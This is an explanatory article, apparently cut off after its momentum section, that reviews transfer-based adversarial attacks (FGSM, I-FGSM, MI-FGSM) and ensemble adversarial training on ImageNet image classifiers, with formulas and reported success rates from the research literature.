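# Momentum, input-diversity and translation-invariant transfer attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models

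## Adversarial examples and why the strongest ones did not transfer

An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. A person usually sees nothing wrong with the image. Momentum, input-diversity and translation-invariant attacks, published between 2017 and 2019, are methods for making adversarial examples that fool a classifier whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. Researchers tested them on models that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark in computer vision. Three of these models were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other models to the training data. The usual iterative attack of 2017, run on a single ordinary model, fooled those three less than 10% of the time. By 2019 the new methods, combined and run on several models at once, had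 raised the success rate to about 80%.

### What the attacker has

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use "black-box" for attacks in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A transfer attack requires even less access, because the attacker computes the images on a different model, the surrogate, and submits them to the target without having queried it.

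Transfer attacks work because separately trained models tend to make some of the same mistakes. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to different models learning similar decision boundaries around a given image. In its experiments and later ones, the surrogate and target had also learned the same 1,000 labels from the same dataset, an advantage a real attacker may not have.

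The success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies, and any wrong label counts. Images that a model misclassifies even without an attack would inflate this rate, so Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all seven of their models classified correctly.

### From a budget to an attack

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss J(x, y) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label y of image x. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image instead. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, that gradient has 268,203 entries, one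 for each colour value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

The attacker then wants the image x′ that solves

maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the L∞ norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a mid-grey value of 128 may end anywhere between 112 and 144, about 6% of the full range in either direction, and every value in the image may move at once.

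Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments at budgets of 16 or below because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. The original motivation for a tiny budget was stricter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had in mind changes of less than one level out of 255, which are below the precision of an 8-bit image and should not affect a classifier. A budget of 16 is far larger, so the only basis for calling it harmless is that people barely notice the change.

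The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, solves the problem in one step by pretending that the loss is linear near x. Write g for the gradient and η for the perturbation. Then J(x + η, y) is roughly J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ, and since each ηᵢ has its own separate limit, the best choice is to push every value as far as it may go in the direction of its gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

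The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, or εmn if the n entries of g have average absolute value m. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples this way; the limit ε on the change to each value stays fixed as n grows, so in a large image many negligible changes add up to a large change in the loss.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, comes from the 2016 paper on the physical world. It recomputes the gradient after each of T small steps of size α:

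x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Alternatively, setting the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, ensures that the total change never exceeds ε. Dong and colleagues took 10 steps, so at ε = 16 each step was 1.6. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier used a step size of 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or 20 steps at ε = 16. They chose this number heuristically so that pixel values could reach the ε limit without too much computation.

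With a step size of α = ε/T, an iterative attack moves a pixel value by the full ε only if the gradient for that value keeps the same sign at every step. With ε = 16 and T = 10, a value that goes up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 levels from where it started. FGSM moves almost every value by the full 16 levels.

### A stronger attack that travels worse

Most of the experiments use four normally trained models, meaning models trained only on clean images. Inception v3 (Inc-v3) is a convolutional network whose modules apply filters of several sizes in parallel and join the results. Inception v4 (Inc-v4) has more of these modules in a more uniform layout. Inception-ResNet v2 (IncRes-v2) adds shortcut connections to the Inception modules, so that each module computes a correction to its input rather than a new output. ResNet v2-152 (Res-152) has 152 layers, with shortcut connections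 but no parallel filters.

Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of the four and tried them on the others. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, repeated the exercise with 5,000 images, a budget of 15 and steps of 1. With Inc-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates in percent were:

| Attack | Inc-v3 (surrogate) | Inc-v4 | IncRes-v2 | Res-152 |
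|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Dong and colleagues | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM, Dong and colleagues | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| FGSM, Xie and colleagues | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| I-FGSM, Xie and colleagues | 99.9 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 8.9 |

I-FGSM almost always fools the model it is run on, but its examples usually transfer to other models less well than those from the one-step FGSM. Dong and colleagues report two exceptions among twelve surrogate-target pairs, both with Inc-v3 as the target. Examples from Inc-v4 fooled it 35.8% of the time with I-FGSM and 32.7% with FGSM, and examples from IncRes-v2 fooled it 37.8% and 32.6% of the time, respectively. In Xie and colleagues' larger sample, FGSM transferred better in all twelve pairs.

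Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already observed this effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), where they compared several attacks between two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training images. Their most powerful attack iterated towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. It fooled the model it was computed on in more than 99% of cases, but only 13% of those successes also fooled the other copy, compared with 56% for FGSM. They suggested, but did not investigate further, that iterative methods might "overfit to specific network parameters".

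The size of the gap, however, depends on which images are counted. The percentages above cover only images that had already fooled the surrogate, and on that count FGSM beat ordinary I-FGSM by 56% to 46% between the two copies. When the same researchers sent every image, including those that had failed to fool the surrogate, the target's error rates were 52% and 51%, a negligible difference. The target would have misclassified around a fifth of the images without any attack, and these error rates include them. Dong and colleagues also count the failures but start from images that every model classifies correctly, and by their measure FGSM leads by five to nine points when Inc-v3 is the surrogate. The evidence is firm that I-FGSM's huge advantage on the surrogate did not carry over to the target, but weaker that it made transfer worse.

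### Underfitting and overfitting

The attack papers explain poor transfer as underfitting or overfitting, terms borrowed from model training. Xie and colleagues give the fullest version. A good adversarial example has to raise the loss under both the surrogate's parameters and the target's, which the attacker does not know. On their account, FGSM underfits the surrogate because it relies on a linear approximation that is inaccurate by the end of the step, so it often fails even on the surrogate. I-FGSM overfits by greedily increasing the surrogate's loss until it reaches a poor local maximum, where the loss is high because of some quirk in that model. Dong and colleagues describe such maxima as odd regions near an image where one model's decision boundary differs from those of other models.

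The underfitting half of the explanation has good support. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on the model used to craft the examples for every budget from 2 to 32, so a budget sixteen times larger made almost no difference. Dong and colleagues saw FGSM's success on Inc-v3 fall once the perturbation became large. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined were more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which is a disadvantage for a method that takes one large step in that direction.

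It is harder to establish why the strongest examples did not transfer. The most direct evidence in the attack papers is a plot by Dong and colleagues, in which success on the other three models gradually fell as the number of I-FGSM steps on Inc-v3 rose from 1 to 10. They attributed this to overfitting. But if they set the step size to ε/T, as in their published algorithm, more steps also meant smaller steps, and each pixel value had more chances to go up and come back down. The images made with more steps would then have followed the surrogate's loss more closely but also changed less from the originals.

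In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) ran I-FGSM on a ResNet50 surrogate with a budget of 16, keeping the step size fixed and continuing past ε/α steps with clipping. Transfer improved, then levelled off above FGSM's. They concluded that I-FGSM had been transferring badly because it took too few steps. They also found that transfer rose with the perturbation's L2 norm, but this cannot fully explain the result, since FGSM already makes the largest perturbation the budget allows and still transferred less well. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) also found that more steps helped. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on undefended models by 6.9% on average. However, that attack already included momentum, random transformations and gradient smoothing, so it is weaker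 evidence about plain I-FGSM.

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that performance on new data gets worse as the fit to the training data improves. On the 2022 evidence, plain I-FGSM does not overfit in this sense when allowed to keep running. The evidence still supports the weaker but probably more important claim that something in the perturbation is specific to the surrogate, because the attack scores near-perfectly on the surrogate but poorly on other models.

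An adversarial example can depend on more than the model's parameters. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin et al. printed adversarial images, photographed the prints and fed the photographs back to the same network. At ε = 16, 12.5% of the successful FGSM examples and 40.4% of the successful I-FGSM examples no longer fooled the network after being photographed. These rates are rough because each condition had only 102 images. The iterative perturbations depended on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing changed.

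### How far the analogy with training goes

Dong and colleagues took the comparison further and proposed that making an adversarial example is itself a kind of training. Set side by side, the two problems do look alike:

training: minimise over θ the sum Σᵢ J(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over training images

attack: maximise over x′ the sum Σₖ J(x′, y; θₖ) over surrogates, within the budget ε

Optimising an adversarial image is analogous to training a model. The image corresponds to the parameters, the surrogates to the training data, and transfer to an unseen model to generalisation. An attack on one surrogate therefore fits 268,203 adjustable values to a single data point, so we would expect it to generalise poorly.

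If attacking one surrogate is like training on too little data, adding surrogates should help the attack that fits its data best. Dong and colleagues' hold-out tests support this. I-FGSM, the stronger attack, transfers worse than FGSM from a single surrogate, but it beat FGSM every time they attacked three of the normally trained models together and tested on the fourth. It won by 72.1% to 45.7% with Inc-v3 held out and by 43.5% to 35.9% with Res-152 held out. By the same reasoning, other remedies for poor generalisation might also improve transfer, such as momentum in the optimiser or the random resizing that Xie and colleagues took from data augmentation.

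The analogy between crafting an adversarial example and training a model holds only in part. Zhang and colleagues' results contradict the advice to stop an attack early, which the analogy would suggest because training too long can hurt a model. The surrogate also differs from an ordinary data point because it is itself trained and can be overfitted. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) exploits this by stopping the surrogate's training early, a step with no counterpart in ordinary training, to get a simpler decision boundary and examples that transfer better.

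The more serious gap is that the four normally trained models are not a random sample of models, whereas generalisation in machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same source. Three of the four are variants of Inception, and all were trained on clean images. Success on a held-out member of that group is therefore weak evidence of success on a model trained differently. Success rates on such models were much lower. I-FGSM examples generated on Inc-v3 fooled the three models with ensemble adversarial training only 7.5%, 6.4% and 4.1% of the time.

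In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and his co-authors concluded that one-step attacks were the best choice against a model the attacker cannot see, and that the poor transfer of iterative examples gave "indirect robustness" to models with no other protection against such examples. If so, a defender worried about transfer attacks could concentrate on one-step examples made on other models.

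## Ensemble adversarial training and its claim of robustness to transferred examples

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained ImageNet classifiers partly on one-step adversarial examples made on other models. They were addressing a problem with an earlier defended model, an Inception v3 that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on one-step examples made on the network itself. That model had done very well against one-step attacks, but much of its apparent robustness came from the way training had distorted its gradients.

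### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, each with its correct label, to the training data. Madry and colleagues, whose formulation Tramèr and his co-authors adopted, asked for parameters θ that keep the loss small even at the worst image within the budget:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max J(x′, y; θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) call the inner maximum the adversarial loss in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. If the adversarial loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the probability of the true label stays above one half for every perturbation within the budget, so none of them can change the model's answer.

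Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a network of ImageNet size, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack. Single-step training uses FGSM or a close variant, and multi-step training uses I-FGSM or projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM started from a random point within the budget. An ordinary training update needs one gradient computation per image. Perturbing the image first adds one more for a single-step attack and ten more for a ten-step attack.

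Madry and colleagues found that multi-step training worked on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits, as long as the attack came close to the true maximum. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues had tried iterative examples in 2016 and gained no robustness for the extra cost, so they settled for one step. They perturbed 16 of the 32 images in each batch and drew a new budget of up to 16 for each one, because a network trained at a single fixed budget became robust only to that budget. Their attack, the single-step least-likely-class method (Step-LL), moves the image towards the class y_LL that the model considers least probable:

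x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL))

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" avoided FGSM because the FGSM formula contains the true label. A network trained and tested on FGSM examples classified 87.0% of the adversarial images correctly at ε = 16, but only 76.6% of the clean ones. The one-step perturbation was so predictable that the network could learn to infer the label from it, an effect the paper named label leaking.

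At ε = 16, adversarial training with Step-LL raised the network's accuracy on Step-LL images from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by less than one point. Against the iterative version of the same attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Kurakin and his co-authors did not see this as a serious weakness against an attacker without access to the parameters, because their iterative examples seldom transferred between models.

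### The degenerate solution

When a one-step attack replaces the inner maximum, training minimises the average of J(x_FGSM, y; θ). The parameters θ now enter twice, because the attack computes x_FGSM from the gradient of the same network that training is adjusting. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach a low training loss in two very different ways. In the solution that the defender wants, no image within the budget has a high loss:

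J(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max J(x′, y) ≈ 0

In the other, which they call degenerate, images with a high loss still exist but the one-step attack does not find them:

J(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max J(x′, y)

As a simplified example, suppose moving an image in one direction lowers the loss slightly over the first level or two and then raises it steeply, while in the opposite direction the loss rises slightly and then stays low. The gradient reflects only how the loss changes very close to the image, so it points in the opposite direction, and FGSM moves all 16 levels that way to an image the network classifies easily. The steep rise remains, but training on FGSM examples never reaches it.

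This is a case of gradient masking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, define as making the gradient useless to an attacker without substantially moving the boundaries between classes. They say such defences are highly vulnerable to transferred examples, because an attacker can use a different model's gradient to cross the nearly unchanged boundaries.

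Tramèr and his co-authors tested for the degenerate solution on the 2016 network, which they call v3adv (Inc-v3adv here), and on an Inception-ResNet v2 that they trained the same way (IncRes-v2adv). They first estimated how much of the maximum loss a one-step attack produces. The true maximum is unknown, so they used the loss from an iterative attack as a lower bound. They report that, over 1,000 test images, Step-LL "gets within 19%" of the optimum loss on an ordinary Inc-v3, and that the ratio drops to 7% on Inc-v3adv.

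Percentages such as "within 7%" appear to give the loss from a one-step attack as a share of the loss from a strong iterative attack. Read literally, "within 7%" would describe a nearly perfect attack, the opposite of what Tramèr and colleagues conclude. In their MNIST appendix, this ratio falls from 17% to 0% for one network after adversarial training, which they describe as a degraded attack. On this reading, Step-LL produced about a fifth of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inc-v3 and about a fourteenth on Inc-v3adv. For Inception-ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%.

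Two further measurements fit this reading. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, was only 0.13 on Inc-v3 and fell to 0.02 on Inc-v3adv. The average gradient norm was larger on Inc-v3adv (0.17) than on Inc-v3 (0.10), so the adversarially trained network's gradients had not vanished, but they pointed in unhelpful directions.

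### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature lies very close to the image, an attacker should be able to avoid it by moving a short way before computing the gradient. The R+FGSM attack does this. It takes a random step of size α and spends what remains of the budget on a gradient step:

x° = x + α · sign(random noise), x′ = x° + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x°, y))

R+Step-LL is the same attack aimed at the least likely class. With ε = 16 and α = 8, every pixel value first moves 8 levels up or down at random, then 8 levels in the direction indicated by the gradient. If both moves are in the same direction, the value ends 16 levels from its original value; otherwise it returns to it. If the two directions are unrelated, about half of the values do not change, so the attack seems to leave much of its perturbation budget unused.

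Tramèr and his co-authors compared it with Step-LL and with a two-step iterative attack on 10,000 test images, in each case with full access to the model. The error rates in percent were:

| Attack | Inc-v3 | Inc-v3adv | IncRes-v2 | IncRes-v2adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
| R+Step-LL | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Iterative, two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

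The random step raised the error on every network, and on Inc-v3adv the error more than doubled, from 26.6% to 64.8%. The comparison with the two-step attack is probably the most informative. Both attacks finish with a gradient step of the same size, but one starts with a random step and the other with a gradient step. Starting with the gradient step worked better on every network except Inc-v3adv, where the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction.

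Transferred examples exposed the same weakness without any access to the defended model. Step-LL examples made on Inc-v4 gave Inc-v3adv an error rate of 36.3%, ten percentage points more than examples made on Inc-v3adv itself. An attacker with full access should do better than one without, so this result suggests that something is wrong with the model's own gradient. Step-LL examples made on Inc-v3 produced 39.2% errors on Inc-v4, while those made on Inc-v3adv produced 31.1%. Training had weakened the attack itself, making its examples less harmful even to an undefended network.

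Single-step training gave some protection against transferred examples. Step-LL examples from Inc-v4 caused 36.3% errors on Inc-v3adv and 43.8% on the undefended Inc-v3, and the two networks have the same error rate on clean images. The protection was much smaller than the fall in error rate from 69.6% to 26.6% under direct attack had suggested.

Tramèr and his co-authors tried training an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples. It classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. In a 2020 amendment to the paper, they reported that Wong and colleagues had since made a very similar method work by tuning the sizes of the random and gradient steps and stopping training early. Multi-step training on ImageNet was still an unsolved problem in 2017, but others later returned to forms of adversarial training that need more computation. In *Adversarial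 Logit Pairing* (2018), for example, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow ran it "at unprecedented scale on ImageNet".

### Taking the examples from other models

Ensemble adversarial training generates most of its adversarial examples on other networks, which were trained beforehand and stay fixed. The network being trained therefore cannot weaken these examples by changing its own gradients. To the extent that adversarial examples transfer, those from the fixed networks also approximate the inner maximum well.

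Each training step uses a batch of 16 clean images and a source model newly drawn at random from the fixed networks and the network being trained. Step-LL, run on the source model, perturbs half of the images, and the network being trained then trains as usual on the mixture of clean and perturbed images.

Tramèr and his co-authors trained three networks in this way:

| Defended model | Name in the paper | Fixed source models |
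|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | v3adv-ens3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | v3adv-ens4 | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50, Inception-ResNet v2 |
| IncRes-v2ens | IRv2adv-ens | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 |

The numbers 3 and 4 in the model names include the network being trained as a source. A third of the perturbed images for Inc-v3ens3 therefore came from the network's own gradient, as did a quarter of those for Inc-v3ens4. The researchers held out the same three networks for testing in every case: Inception v4, ResNet v1-50 and ResNet v2-101.

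Inception v3 supplied training examples for all three defended models, so when Dong and colleagues attacked them from Inc-v3, their surrogate had the same architecture as a model the defence had trained against. They also used Inc-v4, which has the same architecture as a held-out model, and Res-152, which is on neither the training list nor the held-out list.

In principle, ensemble adversarial training needs less computation per batch than ordinary adversarial training, because the gradients of the fixed networks can be computed once and stored. Tramèr and his co-authors did not store them, and had to cut the batch size to 16 to fit all the models in memory. The two Inception v3 models trained this way also took longer to converge, needing 280 epochs compared with 187 for Inc-v3adv. The researchers attributed this to harder examples and smaller batches.

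### Twenty transferred attacks

For the main experiment they took 10,000 random test images and a budget of 16/256 on a scale from 0 to 1, practically the same as 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. They ran five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD) on each of the three held-out networks and on all three together. That makes 20 transferred attacks, and for each defended model they reported the highest of the 20 error rates. The last column below subtracts the error on clean images, and all figures are percentages or percentage points:

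| Model | Clean error | Step-LL with full access | Worst transferred attack | Worst minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Inc-v3adv | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 | 18.8 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 10.4 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 9.2 |
| IncRes-v2 | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 24.8 |
| IncRes-v2adv | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 14.7 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 6.8 |

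These error rates include mistakes the models make without any attack, and IncRes-v2ens already misclassified about 20% of clean images. Assuming that every image misclassified when clean stays misclassified under attack, we can roughly convert the error rates to the attack papers' success rates. The worst attack then succeeded on about 9% of the images that IncRes-v2ens had classified correctly, compared with 12% for Inc-v3ens4, 14% for Inc-v3ens3 and 24% for Inc-v3adv. These figures are approximate, partly because the clean error comes from the full test set and the attack error from a sample of it.

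The table also helps separate the effects of each part of the training. For Inception v3, older single-step adversarial training produced the largest drop in the worst transferred error, from 51.2% to 40.8%. Switching to examples from other models lowered it by another seven points. Adding another source model, the only difference between Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, lowered it by just 0.6 points, which is within the sampling error for 10,000 images. It also raised the error under a direct Step-LL attack from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the network being trained, and only marginally from the variety of sources.

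They also checked whether gradient masking remained by measuring the loss from a one-step attack as a share of the loss from an iterative attack. Inc-v3ens3 scored 13%, Inc-v3ens4 18% and IncRes-v2ens 14%. All three lie between the adversarially trained networks (7% and 8%) and the undefended ones (19% and 17%), so masking had weakened but not disappeared. A two-step iterative attack again beat a random step followed by a gradient step, as it should when the gradient at the image is informative.

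For each of 500 correctly classified images, the researchers also looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that would each fool the network. On Inc-v3 they found more than 50 for 30% of the images. On Inc-v3adv, at budgets of 10 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images but at least 90 for most of the rest. On Inc-v3ens3 only a small fraction of images had many such perturbations, which they took as a sign of a more robust model. But the search relies on the network's own gradient, so it finds fewer perturbations where that gradient is misleading. The researchers gave this explanation for the many zeros on Inc-v3adv, and it could also account for part of the improvement on Inc-v3ens3.

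The MNIST results were more mixed than those in the ImageNet table. Training with examples from three other networks lowered the worst transferred error for all four architectures, although for one the change was only from 8.9% to 8.8%. Training with examples from one other network raised the error of a fully connected architecture from 32.5% to 38.6%.

### First place in the first round

IncRes-v2ens also faced attacks its designers had not chosen, as a baseline defence in the competition on adversarial attacks and defences that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. In the first development round, which closed on 1 August 2017, it ranked first of 70 submissions with a score of 95.3%, while the runner-up scored 89.9%.

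The score is the average accuracy on images from all submitted attacks, including weak ones. The organisers assigned each batch of images a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16. They chose images that are easy to classify, and the model scored 97.9% on these without any attack. Losing fewer than three points under attack is impressive, but this test is easier than measuring accuracy against the worst of 20 attacks at the full budget.

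Tramèr and his co-authors then published the model, so attackers could compute its gradients directly. In the final round the same network scored 77.3% on average, placing 56th, and 1.9% against the most damaging attack. The averages alone do not show how much of the fall came from access to the parameters and how much from two months of improvement in the attacks.

### What the claim covered

Tramèr and his co-authors claimed robustness against what they call a non-interactive black-box adversary. This transfer attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure, including the defence, and can draw images from the same distribution, but does not know the randomness used in training. Their test was slightly harsher than this definition because their surrogates were trained on the same images as the target. The claim did not cover attackers who could query the model and see its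 confidence scores. Tramèr and his co-authors noted that such an attacker could estimate the gradient and then use R+FGSM.

In an earlier version of the paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the method significantly boosts robustness to "all attacks transferred from the holdout models". In the version they amended in April 2020, the claim covers only "the attacks we transfer from the holdout models". The experiment supports the narrower claim, because testing 20 attacks from 2017 doesn't show how robust the models are to attacks developed later.

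The paper also contains a theorem about future attackers. In its informal version, a model that is robust to the fixed attackers used in training has bounded error against a new attacker, provided that the new one is not "much stronger" on average. The formal version comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on data from one source and tested on data from another. Let R̂ be the average loss on the N adversarial examples used in training, and R the expected loss on examples from a future attacker A*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class H satisfies

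|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ disc(A_train, A*) + 2R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

R_N(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well models of this class can fit random labels. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, as does the last term, so with enough data only the discrepancy distance remains:

disc(A_train, A*) = average over training attackers Aᵢ of [ max over h₁, h₂ of |Pᵢ(h₁ = h₂) − P*(h₁ = h₂)| ]

Here Pᵢ(h₁ = h₂) is the probability that models h₁ and h₂ give the same answer on an image from attacker Aᵢ, and P* is the same probability for the future attacker. The distance is small if no pair of models agrees much more often on one attacker's images than on the other's. Tramèr and his co-authors describe this as requiring that models rank in roughly the same order of robustness against the new attack as against the old ones.

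The condition is so strong that the theorem offers little practical assurance. The distance is determined by the worst pair of models in the class. If the class is flexible enough to contain two networks that agree on one attacker's images and disagree on another's, the distance approaches its maximum of 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The proof also leaves out the clean images and the adversarial examples made from the network being trained. The researchers did not present the theorem as a guarantee for ImageNet. They wrote that stronger formal guarantees appeared out of reach at that scale and relied on their experiments. A successful new attack would not contradict the theorem, since the distance could be large for that attack.

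The claim of robustness did not cover attackers with full access to the model. Tramèr and his co-authors reported that the three defended models fail against both the iterative least-likely-class attack and R+Step-LL, with error rates similar to those of Inc-v3adv. They did not give exact figures, but the iterative attack had reduced Inc-v3adv's accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 16. Wiyatno and colleagues likewise list R+FGSM as an attack that still gets around the defence. Many images within the perturbation budget still fool these models, and the training mainly made them harder to find by attacking a different model.

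They accepted this weakness because an attacker without the parameters can use such methods only as far as the examples transfer. In their tests the examples transferred poorly. R+Step-LL caused an error rate of 64.8% on Inc-v3adv when run on that network, but only 31.4% when the examples came from Inc-v4, less than plain Step-LL achieved from the same source. The strongest of the 20 attacks were FGSM attacks, ahead of the iterative ones, and attacking all three held-out networks together worked no better than attacking them one at a time. The defended models' low error rates therefore depended on the poor transfer of the iterative attacks of 2017, which an attacker might be able to improve.

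## Momentum: accumulating gradients across attack steps

Momentum is a technique for speeding up gradient descent that dates from 1964. Plain gradient descent follows the current gradient. With momentum, the optimiser follows a running total of past gradients, called the velocity, so a brief reversal of the gradient does not reverse its direction. Dong and colleagues added momentum to I-FGSM to create the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). They wanted an attack that fooled the surrogate as reliably as I-FGSM but transferred better to other models.

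### The algorithm line by line

The attacker chooses the budget ε, the number of steps T and a decay factor μ, which sets how much weight past gradients keep. The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, with an empty total, g₀ = 0, and a step size of α = ε/T. At each step the attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y), exactly as in I-FGSM, and then makes two updates:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

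xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first update multiplies the old total by μ and adds the new gradient divided by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The second update moves each pixel value up or down by α, depending on the sign of its total.

I-FGSM does not need to divide the gradient by its L1 norm, because the sign function discards the gradient's scale. The scale matters in a running total, and Dong and colleagues noticed that it varied from step to step. The loss is a likely cause. Its derivative with respect to the true label's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives to the true label. When p is 0.99 the derivative is −0.01, and once the attack has pushed p down to 0.01 it is −0.99, which is 99 times as large in magnitude. Without the division, gradients from steps after the model was fooled could outweigh the earlier ones. With it, the absolute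 values of each gradient sum to 1, so every step counts equally before the decay is applied. Dong and colleagues add that any other norm would also work.

Writing ĝᵢ for the normalised gradient at step i and expanding the first update gives

gₜ₊₁ = ĝₜ + μĝₜ₋₁ + μ²ĝₜ₋₂ + … + μᵗĝ₀

When the decay factor μ is 0, the attack uses only the current gradient. Normalising that gradient doesn't change its sign, so the attack is the same as I-FGSM. When μ = 1, the total is the unweighted sum of all the normalised gradients so far. When μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps back has an eighth of the weight of the current one.

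Values of the decay factor μ above 1 give older gradients more weight than newer ones. At μ = 2 and ten steps, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the final sum, and the other nine have a combined weight of 511. As μ grows further, every step follows the sign of the first gradient, and since T steps of ε/T add up to ε, the result is FGSM. Increasing μ from 0 therefore moves the attack from I-FGSM toward FGSM.

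The sign function also removes part of what momentum does in ordinary optimisation, where a larger velocity produces a longer step and speeds up the search. In MI-FGSM, each step changes a pixel value by α however large its accumulated gradient is, so momentum affects only the direction of the change.

### Two pixels, three steps

Take an image with two pixel values, a step size of 1.6 and three normalised gradients, and suppose for the moment that both attacks meet the same gradients:

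| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves | Running total, μ = 1 | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (+1.6, +1.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (−1.6, +1.6) | (0.3, 1.3) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.6) | (+1.6, +1.6) | (0.7, 1.9) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
| Total | | (+1.6, +4.8) | | (+4.8, +4.8) |

The attacks differ only at the second step, where the gradient for the first pixel turns slightly negative (−0.2). I-FGSM takes a full step back because the sign function ignores magnitude. In MI-FGSM, the 0.5 from the first step outweighs the −0.2, so the pixel keeps rising and ends 4.8 levels up instead of 1.6. If μ were below 0.4, the total at step 2 would be negative and the two attacks would make identical moves.

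In a real run the gradients would not stay the same. The two attacks have different images after the second step, so they would compute the third gradient at different points, and their paths could move further apart.

### Results from a single surrogate

Dong and colleagues ran the attack on their 1,000 correctly classified images with ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. These are the success rates of MI-FGSM in percent, with a row for each target and a column for each surrogate:

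| Target | From Inc-v3 | From Inc-v4 | From IncRes-v2 | From Res-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 53.6 |
| Inc-v4 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 62.1 | 48.9 |
| IncRes-v2 | 48.0 | 54.9 | 99.5 | 44.7 |
| Res-152 | 35.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 | 98.5 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 15.1 | 19.8 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 20.9 | 21.7 |
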